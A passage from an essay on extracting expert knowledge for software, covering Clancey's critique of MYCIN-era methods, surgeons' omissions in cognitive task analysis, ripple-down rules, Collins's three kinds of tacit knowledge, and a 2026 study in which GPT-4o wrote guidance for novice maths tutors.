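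This changes how an engineer tests the program. If the job is extraction, the natural test is whether the program gives the same answer as the expert. Suppose both diagnose a chest infection, but the patient also has a rash that the infection doesn't explain. The program passes that test but fails Clancey's, which is whether the diagnosis accounts for the symptoms that need explaining. His approach also lets engineers use methods that no expert has in mind. SACON, the program that chose ways to analyse aircraft wings, estimated stresses with simplified equations, and on Clancey's view it doesn't matter whether any human specialist works that way.

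Clancey (1993), in *Guidon-Manage Revisited*, went on to question where engineers should do this work. He had built programs to teach medical diagnosis at Stanford from 1975 to 1987, and none of the medical programs he had worked on, including MYCIN, was in routine use. He summed up his new view as "Practice cannot be reduced to theory", meaning that no description of what people know and do will ever be complete. He now wanted designers to work in the classroom or hospital, with students and teachers from the start, and to produce a series of versions that were each useful. They would plan the layout of the room and the division of work as well as the software.

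The fact that doctors didn't use MYCIN is poor evidence that an expert's knowledge can't be extracted. A program could contain everything a specialist knows and still go unused because doctors don't have time to type in the patient's details. Clancey's experience supports designing software with its users, but that would be good advice even if Feigenbaum were right about what is in experts' heads.

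A defender of extraction could add that some of what experts say in interviews was clearly in their heads before the interview. A doctor who says that a white cell count below 2,500 is low learned the figure years ago and would give it to anyone who asked. Clancey would reply that she produces the sentence afresh each time. Perhaps she does, but something in her makes her say 2,500 and not 4,000, and Feigenbaum wanted to copy that.

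There is also a reason why people talk about knowledge as a possession. Gaines, in *Knowledge Level Modeling of Agents, Organizations and Technologies*, imagines someone keeping track of which tasks other people can do. A full list for each person would be very long. It is shorter to note which items of knowledge each task requires, and to say that a person can do the task if she has them all:

K(task) ⊆ K(person)

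Ten items of knowledge allow up to 2¹⁰ = 1,024 different combinations, so a short list of what someone "has" can summarise a great many abilities. This supports talking about knowledge as something people have, but it doesn't show that an expert's head contains items to extract. Gaines treats the items as labels that an observer chooses for convenience.

### What surgeons leave out

If experts have knowledge that they fail to mention, a better interview should bring some of it out. Cognitive task analysis is a family of interview methods for doing this. The interviewer takes an expert through a task and asks at each step what she does, what she looks for and what else she might have decided.

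Clark, Pugh and colleagues (2012), in *The Use of Cognitive Task Analysis to Improve Instructional Descriptions of Procedures*, compared three ways of getting trauma surgeons to describe an emergency procedure for keeping blood flowing through a damaged thigh artery with a temporary tube. Four surgeons described it from memory, five did so with instruments and visual aids in front of them, and one had a full task-analysis interview. The surgeons who relied on memory left out almost 70 per cent of what a novice would need. But the standard of completeness came largely from the single full interview, so it favoured that method and could not reveal anything that this surgeon had also missed.

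For *Assessing the teaching of procedural skills*, an earlier study presented in 2007, Sullivan, Ortega and colleagues recorded three surgeons teaching a colonoscopy. They then interviewed the surgeons and listed 26 steps and 16 decisions. The table gives the share of the steps and of the decisions that the surgeons had mentioned while teaching.

| Surgeon | Steps mentioned | Decisions mentioned |
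|---|---|---|
| A | 50% | 43% |
| B | 30% | 25% |
| C | 26% | 38% |

These samples are tiny, but the surgeons left out at least half of the steps even though they were trying to teach. Similar research on cricothyrotomy, an emergency cut into the airway, compared three surgeons' teaching with a list that drew on interviews with three others. The three teachers mentioned under half of the listed items in their lessons and about two thirds in proper interviews.

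The improvement supports Feigenbaum's side. The surgeons could supply many of the missing steps when asked the right question, as one would expect if the knowledge was there but hard to get at. This also fits Newell's distinction between knowledge and access. By the principle of rationality, a surgeon who knows a step, wants to teach it and can speak should mention it. She doesn't, but a question is enough to elicit it, whereas no question would get the cyclist to state the radius of her turn.

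The remaining third is harder to interpret. Some of those surgeons may have performed steps they could not describe even with help, or may have worked slightly differently from the colleagues who contributed to the list. The lists also contain only what somebody managed to say, so they can't measure how many aspects of the operation, such as how hard to press, no surgeon has ever put into words.

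### Rules that experts write by correcting a program

While maintaining a medical program called Garvan ES-1, Paul Compton and Bob Jansen came to doubt that knowledge could be extracted from experts. From 1984, the program added comments to patients' biochemistry reports at the Garvan Institute in Sydney to help general practitioners interpret them. Compton and Jansen noticed that when someone asked experts about a conclusion, the experts justified it rather than reporting how they had reached it. *Simulated Expert Evaluation of Multiple Classification Ripple Down Rules*, a later paper on their method, adds that the justification varies with the context in which someone asks for it.

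If you thought an animal was a frog and ask a zoologist why it is a toad, she may point to its short back legs. If you thought it was a leopard, she will probably mention that it croaks. Both answers are good, but neither defines a toad. An engineer who turned the first answer into the rule "if the back legs are short, it is a toad" would misclassify other short-legged animals, such as dachshunds.

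Compton and Jansen's method, *ripple-down rules*, stores each justification together with the mistake it corrected. Richards illustrates it with animals, roughly as follows:

1. An animal that croaks arrives. The expert enters the rule "if it croaks, it is a frog", and the program stores this animal alongside the rule.
2. A growling animal with black spots arrives. The program has no answer, so the expert adds "if it has black spots, it is a leopard". The program will try this rule only on animals that don't croak.
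3. An animal arrives that croaks and has both black spots and short back legs. The program answers "frog", and the expert says that it is a toad. She compares it with the stored frog and picks out a difference, the short back legs. The program attaches "unless its back legs are short, in which case it is a toad" to the frog rule.
4. A black animal with black spots arrives. The program answers "leopard", and the expert adds a similar exception for panthers.

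The expert only has to notice a wrong answer and pick a feature that separates the new case from an old one. She doesn't have to give a general definition of a toad. The exception must include a condition that isn't true of the stored frog, so the program will still call that animal a frog. The exception doesn't affect the leopard rule either, because that rule applies only to animals that don't croak.

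The drawback of this simplicity is that experts may have to enter the same information more than once. If the zoologist later wants the program to classify each animal as an amphibian or a mammal as well, the basic version of the method needs ten rules instead of five. A later version, which lets the program give several answers, needs eight for the same animals.

The best-known medical system of this kind was PEIRS, which interpreted reports at St Vincent's Hospital in Sydney. In its first nine months, a staff pathologist with no programming skills added over 950 rules during routine work. According to Menzies (1996), in *Assessing Responses to Situated Cognition*, it covered 20 per cent of human biochemistry and its diagnoses were 99 per cent accurate. Maintaining a system with 2,000 such rules took a few minutes a day. Garvan ES-1 allows a rough comparison with the older way of working,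 because its builders reconstructed it. The original had about 650 rules and the new version had about 550 simpler ones, which people could write at ten an hour instead of two a day. Some of that gain may have come from doing the job a second time.

These results are impressive for a method that involves almost no prior analysis, and they count against the idea that builders must begin with a detailed model of expertise, as in KADS. Compton's *Publications* lists a 2021 book on ripple-down rules, written with B. H. Kang and subtitled "The Alternative to Machine Learning".

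But a finished set of ripple-down rules is an odd description of an expert, because its structure depends on the order in which the cases arrived. Two pathologists who agreed about every report would produce different rules if they saw the reports in a different order. Newell would say that the two sets of rules encode the same knowledge, and this seems right, at least for the cases that both have covered. The method also works only when the relevant feature is in the record. If a doctor reaches her diagnosis because the patient looks ill, but the record contains only blood tests, the program can't show her the difference she relied on.

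### How much of the critique should an engineer accept?

Clancey and Compton belonged to a movement called situated cognition, which held that knowledge depends heavily on the context in which people use it. Menzies distinguished two versions of this idea. In the weak version, explicit descriptions of knowledge are useful, but using them keeps changing them. In the strong version, symbolic descriptions are the wrong basis for intelligent programs.

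Menzies rejected the strong version. It had appealed to people partly because some successful programs seemed to have no logical form. In 1987 the AI researcher Drew McDermott gave the example of a theory of physical processes, which he said nobody could write down as axioms, but other researchers later ran the theory on what was in effect a theorem prover. Menzies also cited Alonso Vera and Herbert Simon, who objected that they could not tell what the strong version predicted or what experiment would test it.

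He found more evidence for the weak version. In a study by Mildred Shaw, geologists built models of the same subject, reviewed one another's, and returned to their own after twelve weeks. One expert then understood only three fifths of her own model. She understood 31.2 per cent of a colleague's model and agreed with 8.3 per cent of it. If experts had a fixed body of knowledge, one would expect them to recognise their own models after three months. But programmers often can't follow code they wrote three months ago, so the problem may have been the notation rather than the knowledge.

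Garvan ES-1 is a better example because it interpreted results from laboratory equipment that didn't change during the program's lifetime, so its rules should eventually have been complete. Yet after years of maintenance, its experts were still finding major errors. Menzies plotted the number of rules against time to see whether growth was slowing. A straight line and a flattening curve fitted the points about equally well, and the institute retired the program before anyone could find out which was right.

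Writing a theory down can also show an expert that it is wrong. A scientist named Smythe had published a model of glucose regulation in an international journal. Compton and a colleague put it into a form a computer could check and found that it could explain only 69 per cent of the known observations. Menzies later extended the check to more observations, and the figure fell to 55 per cent. An engineer who simply extracted Smythe's knowledge would have copied the errors, which Smythe himself found new and exciting.

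Another piece of evidence is less convincing. Jason Catlett gave a learning program either all or half of the available examples for eleven problems. With all the examples rather than half, its error rate fell by an average of 0.97 per cent and its decision trees grew by 53 per cent. Menzies concluded that experience keeps reorganising a model. But a tree can also grow by adding branches for chance patterns in the data, and the small gain in accuracy suggests that some of the growth came from such branches.

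One group reported that a toolkit of 13 reusable methods had cut the time to build nine applications from between 63 and 250 days to between 1 and 17 days. Menzies objected that the group had not controlled for what the finished programs did, so the ones built faster may have been easier to build. In a smaller experiment, people picked out medical facts from transcripts of a doctor interviewing a patient. Those guided by a mature KADS model of diagnosis did no better than those guided by a deliberately vague one. Menzies conceded to a reviewer that none of this settled the question.

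He therefore proposed a test. Skilled programmers would build the same system either by analysing the subject thoroughly before running anything or by starting with almost nothing and correcting mistakes as they appeared. The computer would record the date of every change. A connection between two facts would count as good if it helped the system explain known observations, and the better method would produce more good connections sooner. If analysis proved better, or if the good connections soon stopped changing once a system was in use, engineers could ignore situated cognition.

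This is a sensible test of how to build software, and a fairer one than the Sisyphus projects, but it would not decide between Clancey and Feigenbaum. If experts correct mistakes more efficiently than they answer interview questions, that might be because the mistakes remind them of things they already know. Clancey could instead say that they create the knowledge while correcting the mistakes.

### Collins's three kinds of tacit knowledge

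Part of this dispute may arise because people leave things unsaid for different reasons. Harry Collins, a sociologist of science, sorted these reasons into three groups in his 2010 book *Tacit and Explicit Knowledge*.

| Kind | Why it goes unsaid | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Relational | People keep secrets, or don't realise what others need to hear | A surgeon skips a step that seems obvious |
| Somatic | The body can do something that the person can't do by following instructions | Balancing on a bicycle |
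| Collective | The know-how belongs to a community, and people pick it up by living in it | Riding a bicycle in city traffic |

Collins's most famous evidence came from his study of British groups trying to build a TEA laser, a powerful new type of gas laser that a Canadian laboratory had announced in 1970. He interviewed the groups and reported in 1974 that nobody had succeeded by using published papers alone. The groups that succeeded had all been in touch with people who had a working laser. Talking to someone who knew the literature but had never built one did not help.

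One requirement for a working laser was a short wire to the upper electrode, but at first the builders didn't know this. Those who copied an existing laser copied its short wire too, while a group working from a circuit diagram could connect the right parts with too long a wire and get a laser that failed.

No interview could have extracted this from the early builders, and they did not know it in Newell's sense. If someone had asked them to move the components further apart to make room on the bench, they would probably have agreed, and the laser would have stopped working. They had a design that worked and a habit of copying it. Once somebody noticed that the length mattered, a single sentence could pass the information on. So relational knowledge can become explicit, but only piece by piece, because nobody can list in advance everything a stranger might get wrong.

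Collins thought that somatic knowledge could become explicit too, in the sense that a scientist can describe what the body does. Polanyi's rule for cyclists is an example. It doesn't help learners because people can't calculate and steer fast enough, but a robot might be able to. Collins attributed this difficulty to the limits of human bodies, not of explicit description. An engineer can therefore use such a description to make a machine balance, even though a manual based on it wouldn't teach beginners to ride.

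Collins believed that collective knowledge was different because people learn it only by taking part in a society. A cyclist in traffic, for example, has to judge whether a driver has seen her and what counts as pushing in, and the answers vary between cities and change over time. Collins didn't see how anyone could write all such knowledge down or build a machine that shared it. Language models now make his claim about machines harder to maintain, because they handle many conventions of polite conversation after learning from text. But they store what they have learned in numerical weights, so the conventions are no more explicit than they were before.

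### Can a language model say what experts can't?

Such a model might be able to write down what it finds in experts' behaviour. In *Large Language Models Can Explain Experts Better Than Experts Themselves*, Cho, Funk and colleagues (2026) tried this with mathematics teachers.

The study used 700 short conversations, collected by another team, between tutors and children in the first five years of school. Each conversation stops just after the child makes a mistake and comes with one reply from a novice tutor and one from an expert. In one problem, Mike has four cookies and eats three, and the child answers that he has ten left. Both tutors praised the attempt. The novice also awarded a point, while the expert suggested drawing four cookies and erasing the three that Mike had eaten.

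The team that collected the conversations had also interviewed four expert tutors, using cognitive task analysis, and turned the results into three steps. A tutor should infer the type of error, choose a strategy, and identify the purpose of that strategy. Cho and colleagues tested whether a model could improve on these steps by using examples of what the experts did. They prompted GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, to set out how expert teachers think. In one version, they gave it 320 of the conversations and set no limit on the number of steps. In another, they gave it the same conversations but required three steps, and in a third they gave it no conversations.

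They then recruited people who had never tutored mathematics and gave each of them one set of guidance, or none. After exclusions, each group had between 85 and 99 people. Each person replied to five new mistakes, and GPT-4o scored the replies from 0 to 10 for how useful and how caring they were. The table shows how far the novices' average fell below the experts'.

| Guidance | Gap in points |
|---|---|
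| None | 0.84 |
| Three steps from interviews with experts | 0.43 |
| Written by the model without conversations | 0.48 |
| Written by the model from conversations, three steps only | 0.46 |
| Written by the model from conversations, any number of steps | −0.09 |

The guidance in the last row was significantly better than all the rest. It also scored highest when GPT-4o wrote the replies itself and a third score was added for how human they sounded. On these 122 conversations, it scored about a quarter of a point higher than the interview guidance and about two thirds of a point higher than the experts' own replies.

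GPT-4o had written three of the four sets of guidance and also scored the results, so Cho and colleagues checked its scoring. Eight people with tutoring experience scored a sample of replies, and their ranking agreed fairly well with GPT-4o's (a correlation of 0.71, where 1 is perfect agreement). The agreement was weaker for usefulness, at 0.54. The main results also held when a different company's model did the scoring.

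Cho and colleagues conclude that experts know more than they can tell and that a language model can make some of that knowledge explicit. The comparison with the interviews doesn't quite support this. The interview steps list about ten strategies and ten purposes to choose from, without guidance on when to choose each. The model's eight steps are direct instructions, such as to begin by acknowledging the student's effort. Novices may have done better with the model's steps because direct instructions are easier to follow. Their advantage over the interview group was almost entirely in how caring their replies were, and the difference in usefulness was not significant. Teachers can easily put the advice to be encouraging into words, and the interview steps did include encouragement as one option among many.

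It is also unclear how much GPT-4o learned from the experts. Guidance based on one to three conversations gave unstable results, while guidance based on many more gave consistently good ones, which suggests that the conversations contributed something. But two newer models, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, wrote guidance that worked about as well without seeing any conversations. General tips on correcting students, taken from two university and college websites, also matched GPT-4o's guidance overall. The tips scored 0.4 and 0.6 of a point lower on usefulness, which is the best evidence that the conversations taught GPT-4o something specific about teaching mathematics.

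Cho and colleagues didn't test whether the text describes the experts, or whether it even predicts what they do. They measured whether the replies were good, not whether an expert would have given them. A text that leads people to outscore the experts can't be an exact account of what the experts do. In the cookie example, the eight steps tell a tutor to clarify the concept, ask probing questions, provide an example, encourage another attempt and check the child's understanding. The expert did one or two of these things, and nobody could work out from the steps that she would suggest a drawing.

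Prediction would be easy to test. Researchers could derive a text from one tutor's conversations, show it to readers along with a new mistake, and ask them to pick her reply from several good ones by other tutors. They could then change the situation, for example by making the child suspicious of praise, and see whether the text still predicted her reply. A text could pass this test without describing how she decides, because two tutors can give the same replies while relying on different rules, just as Ann and Ben understood the same hundred sentences. To tell the tutors apart, a researcher would have to correct each one on a single case and see which of her other replies changed.
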